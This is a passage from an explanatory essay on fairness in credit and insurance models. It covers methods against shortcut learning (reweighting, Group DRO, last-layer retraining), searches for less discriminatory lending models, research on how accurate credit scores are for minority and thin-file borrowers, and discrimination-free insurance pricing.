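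Patients with fluid were about three years older on average than patients without it. Models that encoded age more strongly were slightly less fair, with a rank correlation of 0.22. When Brown and colleagues dropped selected patients to widen the age difference to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they matched the ages instead, there was no significant correlation. How strongly a model encoded age was a poor guide to its fairness by itself. Among models that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age after training on the matched data, and by 47% after training on the skewed data. Likewise, the fact that Gillis's mortgage variables reveal age isn't evidence that a lender's model uses age as a shortcut.

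A skin model missed acne more often in older patients, but changing how it encoded age did not reliably change that gap. A shortcut had seemed likely because the model encoded age strongly and acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different in older people, or that the data had too few examples of it. If they are right, removing age from the model would not address the cause. The model may well have had a weak shortcut, however, since the correlation between age encoding and the gap was 0.18, just short of significance, and a correlation of 0.22 in the original X-ray data counted as a detection.

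A lender would need to know each applicant's protected attribute to run this test, and have enough people in each group to measure the gap reliably. A boosted-tree model has no shared layers to adjust, but Brown and colleagues note that resampling or reweighting the data can also vary the encoding, and a lender could do that with trees.

### Reweighting

The simplest remedy is to give more weight to errors about the small group. In the lending example from the previous section, 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants belong to the minority. Predictions based on the employment record are wrong for 5% of the majority and 40% of the minority, while predictions based on cash flow are wrong for 15% of each. If the developer gives each minority applicant nine times the weight of a majority applicant, the two groups count equally. The weighted error is then (5% + 40%)/2 = 22.5% for the employment record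 and 15% for cash flow, so the model learns to use cash flow. Any weight above 3.6 is enough to produce this result.

The developer needs to know who belongs to the minority, at least in the training data. With the weights, 250 fewer minority applicants receive a wrong prediction, but 900 more majority applicants do. The weights also make the model more sensitive to noise, because one wrongly recorded default by a minority borrower counts as nine. By the usual formula for weighted samples, an average estimated from these 10,000 records would be only about as precise as one from 3,600 unweighted records.

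Balancing does not always reduce accuracy. In the X-ray experiment, dropping patients until the ages matched made the models fairer and left the AUC at 0.88. Dharmasiri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple balancing competed well with more elaborate methods when group labels were available. Balancing does little for a model that has already memorised the minority's training examples, because the error on those examples is zero and stays zero when multiplied by nine. Balancing also failed on the real credit files discussed in the next section.

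### Group robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average in the training objective with a maximum. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, define it as choosing the model h that achieves

min over h of [ max over known groups g of (average loss of h within group g) ].

In the lending example, a rule that uses cash flow for everyone would satisfy this objective, with a maximum group error rate of 15%. A rule that uses a different feature for each group has the same maximum but makes 900 fewer mistakes. Because the objective depends only on the worst group's error rate, a developer who could use the more accurate rule would need some other reason to prefer it.

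In practice the algorithm gives every group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses as training proceeds, and updates the model on the weighted total. Training only on the worst group would make it jump back and forth. The developer can also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant the developer chooses. This adds C/10 for a group of 100 and C/100 for a group of 10,000, on the assumption that a model will do worse on new members of a small group than its training loss suggests. The developer also has to penalise large network weights heavily or stop training early. Otherwise the network can memorise the minority's examples and get a low training loss on every group while still using the shortcut.

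Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example, and it protects only the groups the developer labeled. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that there is always at least one group whose omission has one of two bad results. Either ordinary training would have satisfied the incomplete objective just as well, or some solution to that objective treats the omitted group worse than ordinary training does. A lender that balanced its model by sex and race could still fail recent immigrants, or treat them worse than ordinary training would.

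Some methods aim to work without group labels by giving extra weight to the examples an initial model gets wrong. In tests on a registry of heart patients, two such methods, Just Train Twice and Automatic Feature Reweighting, had much lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training when no group information was available. Gourabathina and colleagues' own method, which makes a small correction to the model where its errors cluster, beat ordinary training by 0.9 points on that registry and by 6.1 points on intensive-care records. These results are more relevant to credit than results on bird images, since both datasets are tables of data about people.

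### Last-layer retraining

A neural network's early layers turn the inputs into features, and its last layer combines those features into a prediction. Last-layer retraining assumes that the network has learned the right features but gives the shortcut too much weight. The developer trains the network normally, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. The retraining takes only a few passes through the data. Only the small dataset needs group labels, but its size is limited by the size of the smallest group. The method makes less sense outside neural networks. Boosted trees have no last layer to retrain, and because a scorecard is equivalent to a last layer on its own, retraining it means refitting the whole model on balanced data.

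The reproducibility study used correct group labels and applied both methods to networks that had already learned a shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images. The shortcut agreed with the label for 98% of the images in each class, except in the follicle data.

| Task (shortcut) | Before | After last-layer retraining | After Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
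| Smiling face (opacity of a watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Cancerous tissue (colour typical of a hospital) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Mature follicle (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

Neither method was reliable, although the test put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend using images that the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse 32 training images. The network already classified most of them correctly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. Last-layer retraining did much better with the follicles, where it had 93 images per group. Group DRO often needed several hundred passes through the data, though no run took longer than two hours. The validation sets contained only two images from each planted minority group, so choosing the best settings was close to guesswork.

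The study also tested a way to group images without correct labels, by clustering them according to which pixels influenced the network. In the smiling test, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged to it.

The most consistently successful method needed no group labels. It altered images until the network's answer changed. A teacher who knew the right answer then judged whether each change was justified, and the unjustified cases were added to the training data. This raised worst-group accuracy on the squares from 1.8% to 88.3%. The method would be hard to use in lending because nobody can say whether an invented applicant would have repaid, whereas a teacher can see whether an altered face is smiling.

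### Boosted trees against robust training

A lender that already uses boosted trees may gain little from switching to a neural network trained for robustness. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) trained more than 340,000 model configurations on eight tabular datasets and measured accuracy for four groups per dataset, usually defined by race and sex. Tree-based models matched or beat the robust and fairness-trained models on worst-group accuracy. Two alternatives scored slightly higher on one dataset each, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even though the boosted-tree program XGBoost was trained only to minimise average error, it was significantly better than Group DRO and a related method on three of the four largest datasets.

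XGBoost also took far less computing time. On the largest dataset, 12,000 XGBoost runs took one day on an ordinary processor, or about seven seconds each. With one robust method, 3,250 runs took 58 days of graphics-processor time, or about 26 minutes each.

These results seem to contradict the planted-shortcut tests, where average accuracy was useless as a guide to accuracy for the worst group. In Gardner and colleagues' data, the two generally rose together, with a median correlation of 0.87. This is probably because nobody planted a shortcut in these datasets, and no single feature worked almost perfectly for one group while failing another. If so, improving the model generally helps everyone, and the remaining differences between groups come more from limited information than from shortcuts. But the comparison cannot rule out a shortcut that fails for people who differ in some way other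 than race, sex, age or income. It also does not settle whether robust training itself is weak. The robust methods need a model that changes smoothly, so Gardner and colleagues paired them with neural networks, which tend to do worse than trees on tabular data anyway.

Only one of the eight datasets was about credit, and it describes 1,000 people. Once it is divided by age and sex and split into training and test data, only a large difference would be detectable. I think the study is good evidence that trees are a sensible starting point, but weak evidence that they work well for thin-file borrowers.

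### Choosing among equally accurate models

All the methods that balance groups during training face an obstacle in American lending. Lawyers at many lenders believe that using race or sex to build a model counts as disparate treatment, even when the purpose is to reduce a disparity. They see searching among finished models as safer, because the lender trains those models without protected attributes and uses the attributes only to compare the results.

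A search for a less discriminatory model can work because many different models are about equally accurate. Suppose two models each misjudge 700 of 10,000 applicants. The first misjudges 450 of 9,000 majority applicants (5%) and 250 of 1,000 minority applicants (25%). The second misjudges 600 majority applicants (6.7%) and 100 minority applicants (10%). A developer who looks only at average accuracy has no reason to prefer either. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that finding the least discriminatory model is difficult, but that a lender can almost certainly find one less discriminatory than its current model.

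*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders search for fairer models. Most described removing one feature at a time and retraining. This method is weak if the retrained model can use other features in place of the removed one, as happened in Gillis's mortgage simulation. A few described training thousands of candidate models with different designs and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

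How long should a lender keep looking? Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose stopping when

value of a one-point reduction in disparity × expected reduction from one more model ≤ cost of training one more model.

If a lender values each percentage point at $10,000 and a model costs $20 to train, it should stop training models once it expects the next one to gain less than 0.002 points. The lender can't observe that expected gain, so the algorithm calculates an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. In experiments on credit and housing data, each new model gained only hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. These figures come from repeating the same randomised training procedure, so a lender that tried new features or a different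 type of model might find larger gains.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, set a stricter standard than equal accuracy. An alternative qualifies only if it refuses no larger a share of the people who would repay, and approves no larger a share of those who would default, than the current model does. They separate the two errors because each costs the lender a different amount. On a $10,000 loan that earns $1,000 in interest, a default that loses the whole sum costs as much as the lender earns on ten repaid loans. Their method searches all linear models and either returns a less discriminatory one or proves that none exists for that dataset, though the proof does not cover boosted trees.

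A measured disparity can shrink without the lender removing a shortcut. Hays and colleagues measure disparity as a difference in approval rates, which a lender could narrow by approving minority applicants who are not creditworthy. Gillis and colleagues can instead compare how often each group's creditworthy applicants are refused, which is closer to the harm a shortcut does, but selective labels limit that comparison. If a lender picks the model with the smallest measured gap out of thousands, that gap may be small partly by chance, because of who was in the test set, so the lender should measure it again on new applicants.

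Many lenders reject alternative models over tiny losses in performance. One person told Black and colleagues that some modellers would refuse to replace a model that scored 0.5 with one that scored 0.49 on a common measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. The same person said that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or even 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Many lenders also keep the results of discrimination tests from the people who build the models. One engineer described developers being told to change a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it.

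## Credit records: unequal data and unequal error

Laboratory tests that rely on a planted shortcut do not carry over directly to lenders' records, where nobody has planted one, but the shortcut explanation can still be tested. If a model misjudges minority borrowers because it applies the majority's rule to them, a model trained only on minority borrowers should judge them better, but it should do no better if the problem is that their credit files contain too little information. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, ran this test on American mortgage applicants and found that separate models barely helped.

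Blattner and Nelson used files from the credit bureau TransUnion on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017, linked to property deeds, lender records and a marketing database. Credit files do not record race, so they inferred it from names and addresses and put all minorities into one category. They classed applicants as low-income if the bureau's estimate of their income fell in the bottom quarter.

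### How well scores rank different applicants

The credit score studied, VantageScore 3.0, had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. This 7% difference means that, given one applicant who later defaulted and one who did not, the score ranks the pair wrongly about 40% more often when both are minority (19.5% of the time) than when both are non-minority (13.7%). For low-income applicants the AUC was 0.787, 9% lower than the 0.868 for everyone else.

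These figures include people who never got a mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson had to deal with missing repayment outcomes, a problem known as selective labels. Many analysts drop rejected applicants, which can mislead because lenders do not reject people at random. If a lender approves thin-file applicants only when they have large savings, those borrowers will repay well, and a model without data on savings will learn that thin-file applicants are safe. Another common method fills in the missing outcomes from approved applicants with similar files. This adds no new information because it assumes, without evidence, that the rejected applicants would have behaved like the approved ones.

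Blattner and Nelson looked instead at how rejected applicants handled their other debts. About 91% of these applicants had another credit account in the two years after applying. The researchers counted falling at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line as a default.

They could check this substitute on approved applicants, whose mortgage payments they also observed. Of those who defaulted on another debt, 42% also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with about 4% of those who did not. But the substitute missed 65% of the people who fell behind on their mortgages, so it measures general financial trouble reasonably well but mortgage default rather weakly. If minority borrowers tend to keep paying the mortgage and miss card payments, or the reverse, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

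The method also leaves out the 9% of rejected applicants with no other account (13% among people applying to buy a home). These people presumably have some of the thinnest credit files, so the true gap in accuracy may well be wider than the measured one. A lender could get cleaner evidence by approving a small random sample of applicants below its cut-off and tracking who repays, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

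### The model or the file

To test separate models, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using 219 variables from the credit files. Minority applicants made up 23% of the sample. The table gives the AUC of the boosted-tree models on applicants held out of training.

| Training method | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
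| A separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| One model, reweighted so the groups count equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Random forests and logistic regression gave much the same result, as did the comparison by income. AUC cannot detect estimates that are too high or too low for a whole group, but average squared error can. It also hardly changed for the boosted trees and logistic regressions, and it rose for both groups with the random forests. The separate models relied on similar variables in similar ways, so a missed payment seems to mean roughly the same thing in a minority applicant's file as in anyone else's.

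A better model helped both groups. The boosted trees had a higher AUC for minority applicants (0.840) than VantageScore had for non-minority applicants in the same test (0.829). Some of that advantage probably comes from training on mortgage applicants, whereas VantageScore has to work for all kinds of credit. Blattner and Nelson's claim that better prediction technology cannot fix the problem is therefore true of the gap between the groups, but not of the number of mistakes about minority borrowers.

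Blattner and Nelson found that VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score was also less accurate for people with a serious past default. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine categories by file thickness, default history and whether they had ever had a mortgage. Differences in how the groups were spread across these categories accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.

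The detailed figures suggest that the problem is more complicated than thin files alone. Blattner and Nelson call a file thin if it has fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history. About 43% of minority applicants and 30% of the others had thin files. Thin files with no defaults were about equally common in the two groups, at 14% and 15%. Nearly all the difference came from thin files that contained a serious default, which made up 24% of minority applicants' files and 11% of the others'. Missing data may not explain all of the lower accuracy in that category, because people who have all defaulted recently are more alike than a random set of applicants and therefore harder to rank.

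A shortage of information seems to better explain the rest of the gap, which was concentrated among people with no defaults on file. In thin files without a default, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants. One possible reason is that more minority borrowers use lenders that do not report to the main bureaus. Another is that their first defaults are harder to predict because their incomes are more exposed to shocks. Blattner and Nelson found some support for the second reason but could not separate the two reasons' effects.

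This is the best available evidence against the view that credit models misjudge minorities mainly by relying on shortcuts, but the test has two limits. First, it puts all minorities together, so a rule that fails for recent immigrants or seasonal workers would barely show up. Second, every input came from a credit file. In the earlier lending example, a separate model for the minority works better because it can use cash flow. If the employment record were the only input, the separate model would use it too, and the errors would look like a problem with the data rather than a shortcut. The results show that credit files don't contain a much better rule for minority borrowers, but other records might.

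### What a noisy score costs an applicant

To estimate how many approvals the gap costs, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a lender that sees a credit score and some other information, both of which measure an applicant's true risk with random error. They call this error noise. The lender combines the evidence with what it knows about the applicant's group. With a score as the only evidence, the calculation is

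best estimate = w × (risk indicated by the score) + (1 − w) × (average risk in the group),

where w is closer to 1 the less noisy the score is. They estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. Their figures imply a w of about 0.98 for non-minority applicants and 0.87 for minority applicants.

Suppose a lender rates creditworthiness out of 100 and approves anyone it estimates at 70 or more. Its estimate is a weighted average of the applicant's score and their group's average, with less weight on the score when it is noisier. Two applicants have scores of 72, and both come from groups that average 50. If the first applicant's score has a weight of 0.98, the estimate is 71.6 and the lender approves. If the second applicant's score has a weight of 0.87, the estimate is 69.1 and the lender refuses. Noise also raises the estimates of applicants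 who score below their group's average, but when that average is well below the cut-off, this gets few of them approved.

Blattner and Nelson needed the default rate of applicants who only just get approved to estimate how much lenders know. If a lender's information were worthless, borrowers near the cut-off would default no more often than the average borrower. They found borrowers near the cut-off through the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, under which regulators periodically examine whether banks serve poorer areas. Banks lend more in those areas shortly before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans and sees three extra defaults, the default rate near the cut-off is 30%.

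The estimated rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers at the margin and 6.3% for non-minority ones, compared with averages of 5.5% and 4.2%. The 95% confidence interval for minority borrowers at the margin runs from about 2% to 12%, and the data covers only refinancing loans in poorer areas, so the 2.2 figure is rough. The finding that scores are less accurate for minority applicants does not depend on this figure, because the AUC comparison also supports it, using a different method.

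Blattner and Nelson estimated what would happen if credit scores were as precise for minority applicants as for non-minority applicants. The minority approval rate would rise from 37.4% to 45.4%, closing about half of the 17-point gap between the two groups. Almost half of the increase would come from fewer mistaken refusals of applicants a fully informed lender would approve.

The paper's abstract reports this halving for disadvantaged groups in general, but it holds only for minority applicants. The approval rate for low-income applicants rose by just 0.8 points. Mistaken refusals among them rose from 6.2% to 8.6%, while mistaken approvals fell. Some low-income applicants evidently get loans because the lender cannot tell how risky they are.

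### Do scores over- or underpredict repayment?

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) links credit files for more than 25 million people to census and tax records. It uses race as reported by each person or a member of their household, rather than inferring it. In 2020, the median VantageScore 4.0 was 779 for Asian people, 743 for White people, 671 for Hispanic people and 604 for Black people. Lenders typically treat scores of 600 or below as subprime.

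The gap between the median credit scores of Black and White people was 139 points in the whole population but only 79 among people with mortgages. People with low scores are less likely to apply for a mortgage or get one, so studies of mortgage borrowers miss much of the inequality in scores.

Bakker and colleagues tested the scores for bias in two ways and got opposite answers. First they compared people with the same score. Among people aged about 31 to 38 who scored 650 in 2016, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years, compared with 52% of Hispanic, 47% of White and 39% of Asian people. By this test, the score overpredicts repayment for Black borrowers. If the score accounted for race, the average gap between Black and White scores would grow from about 100 points to about 130.

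Then they compared people with the same outcome. Among those who did not fall 90 days behind in the four years, Black people had started with scores 70 points lower than White people. By this test, the score is biased against Black borrowers. However, many of these people had missed payments before the four years began. Among people with no late payment at any time from 1997 to 2020, the gap was about 13 points. This remaining gap must come from items in the file other than payment history, such as balances or the age of accounts.

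Both results can arise without any shortcut. Suppose a score correctly labels 80% of repayers and 80% of defaulters in each of two groups of 100 people. In a group with 20 defaulters, 32 people get a low score and half of them default. In a group with 40 defaulters, 44 people get a low score and 73% of them default. A low score therefore indicates a higher risk of default in the second group, although the score is equally accurate for both. To make it indicate the same risk in each group, the developer would have to lower the scores of people in the second group, including some who would repay. Blattner and Nelson's simulations likewise show that noise and different default rates are enough to produce the pattern at a given score.

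The two studies consider different kinds of information, which is why Blattner and Nelson find that better information raises approvals for minority borrowers, while Bakker and colleagues find that it would widen the gap in scores. A lender that learns a group's average default rate will lower its estimate of how likely everyone in a high-default group is to repay, whereas learning more about each person helps it identify those who would repay. The lender in Blattner and Nelson's model already knows the group average, so it can only learn more about individuals. A real lender may not legally use race this way, so its gains from better data could be quite different.

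Blattner and Nelson found that minority and non-minority mortgage borrowers at the margin default at similar rates, although the gap between the groups at a given score would suggest a difference. Bakker and colleagues suggest that mortgage lenders make up for the score's errors by using other information. That is plausible, but the estimates at the margin are too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points.

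The age pattern supports the idea that young people's credit files contain too little information. Differences in default at a given score were largest for people in their early twenties, then shrank and levelled off by about 30 without disappearing. Bakker and colleagues got similar results from their own prediction of default, and concluded that the cause lies in credit files generally, not in one company's formula. However, their prediction used VantageScore as an input, so it was not a fully independent check.

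### Who gains when lenders adopt machine learning?

A more flexible model will find any patterns in credit files that logistic regression misses, but the benefits may be uneven. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on US mortgages with both kinds of model and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the more flexible one.

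A flexible model could produce this effect by finding real relationships between the permitted inputs and default, such as a debt level that matters only above a threshold. It could also do so by combining those inputs to reconstruct race, as discussed under proxies above. Fuster and colleagues separated the two explanations by adding race and flexibility to the model in steps and measuring the effect of each. They found that flexibility was the main cause. The split depends on which is added first, but they report in a summary for VoxEU that the order did not change their qualitative conclusions.

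A model can widen a racial gap without inferring borrowers' race. Suppose logistic regression assigns a 10% risk to 1,000 borrowers, 100 of whom belong to a minority. By using a debt threshold more accurately, a flexible model separates them into 500 borrowers with a 6% risk and 500 with a 14% risk. If 80 of the minority borrowers are in the riskier half, the average estimate for the minority rises to 12.4%, while the average for the majority falls to about 9.7%.

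This example also helps explain another of their findings. Machine learning increased the differences in interest rates among people who got mortgages but benefited disadvantaged groups in decisions on whether to lend at all. With a risk limit of 8%, the lender previously refused all 1,000 borrowers and now approves 500, including 20 from the minority. With a limit of 12%, it previously approved everyone and now refuses 80 of the 100 minority borrowers. The effect on approvals therefore depends on the cut-off. The approval result is also less secure than the interest-rate result because it is extrapolated from people who got mortgages to people who did not.

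In Blattner and Nelson's models, moving from logistic regression to boosted trees raised the AUC by about 0.05 for both groups. A lender can thus become more accurate about minority borrowers and still charge them more on average. Whether that is unfair depends on one's view of risk-based pricing. This differs from the complaint about shortcuts, which is that borrowers pay for a risk they do not pose.

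### How a file stays thin

A refusal also affects the applicant's next application. Without the loan, the lender does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid, and the credit bureau has no payments on it to record, so the file stays thin and the next score is as noisy as the last. Blattner and Nelson call this possibility "credit score hysteresis", borrowing economists' term for unemployment that persists because people have been out of work.

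They infer the loop from their results and did not track people through it. Bakker and colleagues did track people over time and found that differences in their credit scores were very stable. In 2008 the second-lowest fifth of scorers were 134 points behind the second-highest fifth, and 12 years later the same people were still 122 points behind. The loop would produce this pattern, but so would lasting differences in people's finances. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare similar applicants whom lenders approved or refused more or less by chance.

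Few Americans are entirely outside the credit reporting system. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* cites VantageScore's claim that version 4.0 covers 94% of US adults. Bakker and colleagues found that 93% of Black and 96% of White 35-year-olds had a score. Their sample left out people without a Social Security number and some whom the census missed, so the true shares are probably lower. New immigrants are the clearest case of missing data. US bureaus generally don't have access to foreign credit histories, so someone who has paid on time abroad for twenty years starts with a blank file.

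For many others, the trouble starts with a missed payment rather than a refusal of credit. In their revised abstract, Bakker and colleagues report that by age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of White people have had a debt at least 90 days overdue. Observed income and wealth explain at most 10–35% of the differences between groups. Early defaults are mostly on credit cards, student loans and unpaid bills, whose terms depend little on the borrower's credit score, so more expensive credit is unlikely to be the main cause. These findings are consistent with Blattner and Nelson's data, in which a large share of thin files include serious defaults. A young person who defaults has a bad mark on their record and struggles to get the new credit that would let them show improvement.

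Credit limits may create a second loop. Scores fall when people use a large share of their limit. A $1,500 debt uses 75% of a $2,000 limit but only 15% of a $10,000 limit. Bakker and colleagues found that Black and White people had similar card debts, but Black people had much lower limits and so used a larger share of them, even after adjusting for income and past repayment. The score then partly reflects how much credit earlier lenders were willing to offer.

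High credit utilisation would be a shortcut if it predicted default for people with generous limits but not for people with tight ones. Blattner and Nelson's separate models are some evidence against a racial version of this shortcut, because a model trained only on minority applicants could have given utilisation less weight, but its predictions did not improve. Blattner and Nelson did not compare people with high and low limits, which would be a more direct test.

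### Rent, bank accounts and payday loans

The obvious way out of the loop is to use payments that lenders do not normally see. The applicant from the first section has 14 months of credit history, but her six years of rent receipts show 72 monthly payments that could count in her favour. Bank-account data can also show how regularly money arrives and how much is left before payday.

When Blattner and Nelson removed everything except the credit score from their lending model, mistaken refusals rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income applicants. The information they removed included debt-to-income ratios, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, and whatever loan officers had learned from the applicant. This gives some reason for optimism, because information of this kind already protects some people with uninformative scores, but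 the result does not show that rent or bank data would protect them further.

In a direct test, Blattner and Nelson added records of payday borrowing and default from FactorTrust, a bureau that covers lenders outside the main system, but the accuracy gap between groups did not narrow. These records may have largely repeated information the model already had. They cite earlier research in which the average payday applicant was already behind on more than half of the balances in their ordinary credit file.

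Data of this kind can also hurt the people it is supposed to help. In the survey data that Bakker and colleagues used, 6.9% of Black adults and 2.3% of White adults had taken out a payday loan in the past year. A model that treated payday borrowing as a warning sign would probably lower the scores of a larger share of Black applicants than White applicants. Rent data poses a similar risk. It can improve a tenant's credit file if landlords report only payments made, but if they also report arrears, some tenants will be worse off than with no rent record.

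The 2025 results on income offer a rough guide to what bank-account data might achieve. Bakker and colleagues found that, among people with the same credit score and parental income, Black people were 13.4 percentage points more likely than White people to become seriously delinquent between 2004 and 2008. Adding more than a decade of income records reduced the gap to 10.7 points, and adding home equity and retirement saving barely changed it further. The share of variation in delinquency that the model explained rose from 34.5% to 37.9%.

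This exercise gives income data an unrealistic advantage, because the records included income earned after the period in question, which no lender could know. But it may understate how useful bank account data would be, since annual income does not show whether someone runs out of money every month. On balance, it suggests that cash-flow data would make predictions somewhat more accurate but leave most of the racial difference in default at a given score. That is not necessarily a reason against using cash-flow data, because a person who would repay benefits if the lender can distinguish them from others with the same score, even if the difference between the group averages stays the same.

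Whether rent and bank records can correct a credit score depends on why the score is wrong. They can help an immigrant or a cash payer who is reliable but whose credit file doesn't show it. They are less useful for predicting a default caused by a future job loss or illness. They also can't help someone who is paid in cash, rents informally and leaves few records of any kind.

In *Financial Inclusion in the United States*, Crosignani, Kivell and colleagues (2025) attribute wider access to banking and credit to technological change and pandemic policies. A lender can approve more people simply by accepting more risk, so wider access does not show that lenders judge thin-file applicants more accurately. A lender could test whether rent or bank data improves accuracy by comparing its model's AUC with and without the data, separately for thin-file applicants in each group. Selective labels would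 again limit the test, because the lender most needs to observe repayment by the applicants it has refused in the past, and it would have to lend to some of them first.

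## Insurance premiums: how neutral rating factors stand in for protected traits

Insurers see more of their own mistakes than lenders do, because an insurer that overcharges a driver still observes that driver's claims unless the driver buys elsewhere. But one customer's claims show almost nothing about whether the price was right, so researchers compare the premiums large groups pay with the cost of their claims. Much of the disagreement is about how much these comparisons can prove.

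### Why insurers think a price should match the risk

Under risk-based pricing, a premium covers the claims an insurer expects from a policy, plus expenses and profit. Drivers who never claim pay for those who do, and insurers consider this fair because nobody knew in advance who would crash. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) uses the term "actuarial fairness" for the principle that a premium should equal the expected loss. By this principle, charging everyone the same amount is unfair because low-risk customers subsidise high-risk ones.

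Competition pushes insurers the same way. Suppose half of all drivers cost £200 in claims and half cost £400, and an insurer charges everyone £300. If a competitor can tell them apart and charges the cheaper half £220, the first insurer keeps only customers who cost £400 and pay £300, a problem known as adverse selection.

Most US states prohibit "unfairly discriminatory" rates, meaning price differences that do not fairly reflect differences in expected losses and expenses, according to ProPublica's 2017 investigation *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*. Insurers can therefore charge two groups very different average premiums without breaking the rule. The European Union is stricter about sex, which insurers may not use in pricing even where it predicts claims.

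### Three prices for one customer

A model without the protected trait gives extra weight to whatever correlates with it, as the section on theory explained. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, isolate this effect by defining three prices:

best estimate = expected cost, given the permitted characteristics and the trait

trait-blind price = Σ (best estimate for each group) × (group's share among customers with the same permitted characteristics)

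discrimination-free price = Σ (best estimate for each group) × (group's share of the whole portfolio)

An insurer that removes the protected trait from its model's inputs ends up charging the second price. Nobody at the company calculates the group shares in that formula, but the model learns them implicitly from the data.

Suppose an insurer has two equally large groups of customers. Members of group A cost £100 a year and members of group B cost £200, wherever they live. Group B makes up 80% of customers in one postcode, Northside, and 20% in another of the same size, Southside.

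| Price | A in Northside | B in Northside | A in Southside | B in Southside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | £100 | £200 | £100 | £200 |
| Trait-blind | £180 | £180 | £120 | £120 |
| Discrimination-free | £150 | £150 | £150 | £150 |

Living in Northside costs the insurer nothing extra, yet the trait-blind price is £60 higher there. A member of group A in Northside costs £100 but pays £180 because most of the neighbours belong to group B. The postcode is a shortcut as well as a proxy, since it predicts cost across the whole portfolio but not within either group. The discrimination-free price removes the difference between postcodes, so what people pay no longer depends on their neighbours' group, but it still charges members of group A £50 more than they cost.

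The method lets insurers keep characteristics that affect claims directly. Lindholm and colleagues mention diabetes, which raises health costs and is more common in some ethnic groups. The formula removes only the part of its weight in the model that comes from ethnicity.

They illustrate this with invented health insurance data in which women claim more than men and make up 85% of smokers but 30% of non-smokers. A trait-blind model predicts 0.229 claims a year for a smoker and 0.176 for a non-smoker, so smokers pay about 30% more. The discrimination-free figures are 0.200 and 0.184, a 9% difference. Most of the apparent cost of smoking was the higher cost of insuring women. If women smoked less than men, the correction would instead raise the price for smokers.

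Few researchers can calculate these prices for real customers, because insurers seldom record ethnicity. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* reports that the same four researchers found proxy discrimination in a motor portfolio. Under standard pricing models, young members of one ethnic minority would pay more than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on the price.

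### Objections to the discrimination-free price

To calculate a discrimination-free price, an insurer has to know how much each group claims, so it needs the protected trait for the customers in its training data. This is a problem when customers or regulators do not want the insurer to hold such data. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial solution, a neural network that learns from every customer but needs the trait for only some of them. On artificial data, it clearly outperformed an ordinary network trained only on customers whose trait was known, especially when most of the traits were missing.

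Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the trait from the insurer. A trusted third party holds a deliberately scrambled version of it, receives the insurer's other data, and fits a model for each group. Scrambling need not ruin the result. If the third party's records put 10% of each group from the postcode example in the wrong group, the average costs of the recorded groups are £110 and £190 instead of £100 and £200. Anyone who knows the 10% figure can work back to the original averages, but needs more customers for the same precision because of the extra noise. The paper also covers the case where the amount of noise is unknown.

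The second objection is that the method moves costs between customers. In the smoking example, women cause 53.6% of the claims, but their share of the premiums would fall from 47.8% under trait-blind pricing to 45.7% under discrimination-free pricing. In the postcode example, premiums in Southside rise from £120 to £150, so a competitor that still used trait-blind prices could take most of the customers there. The insurer's income may also fall short, since the discrimination-free prices in the smoking example cover only 110.77 of the 112 claims. Lindholm and colleagues fix that by giving women a weight of 48.3% in the formula instead of their actual 44.8%.

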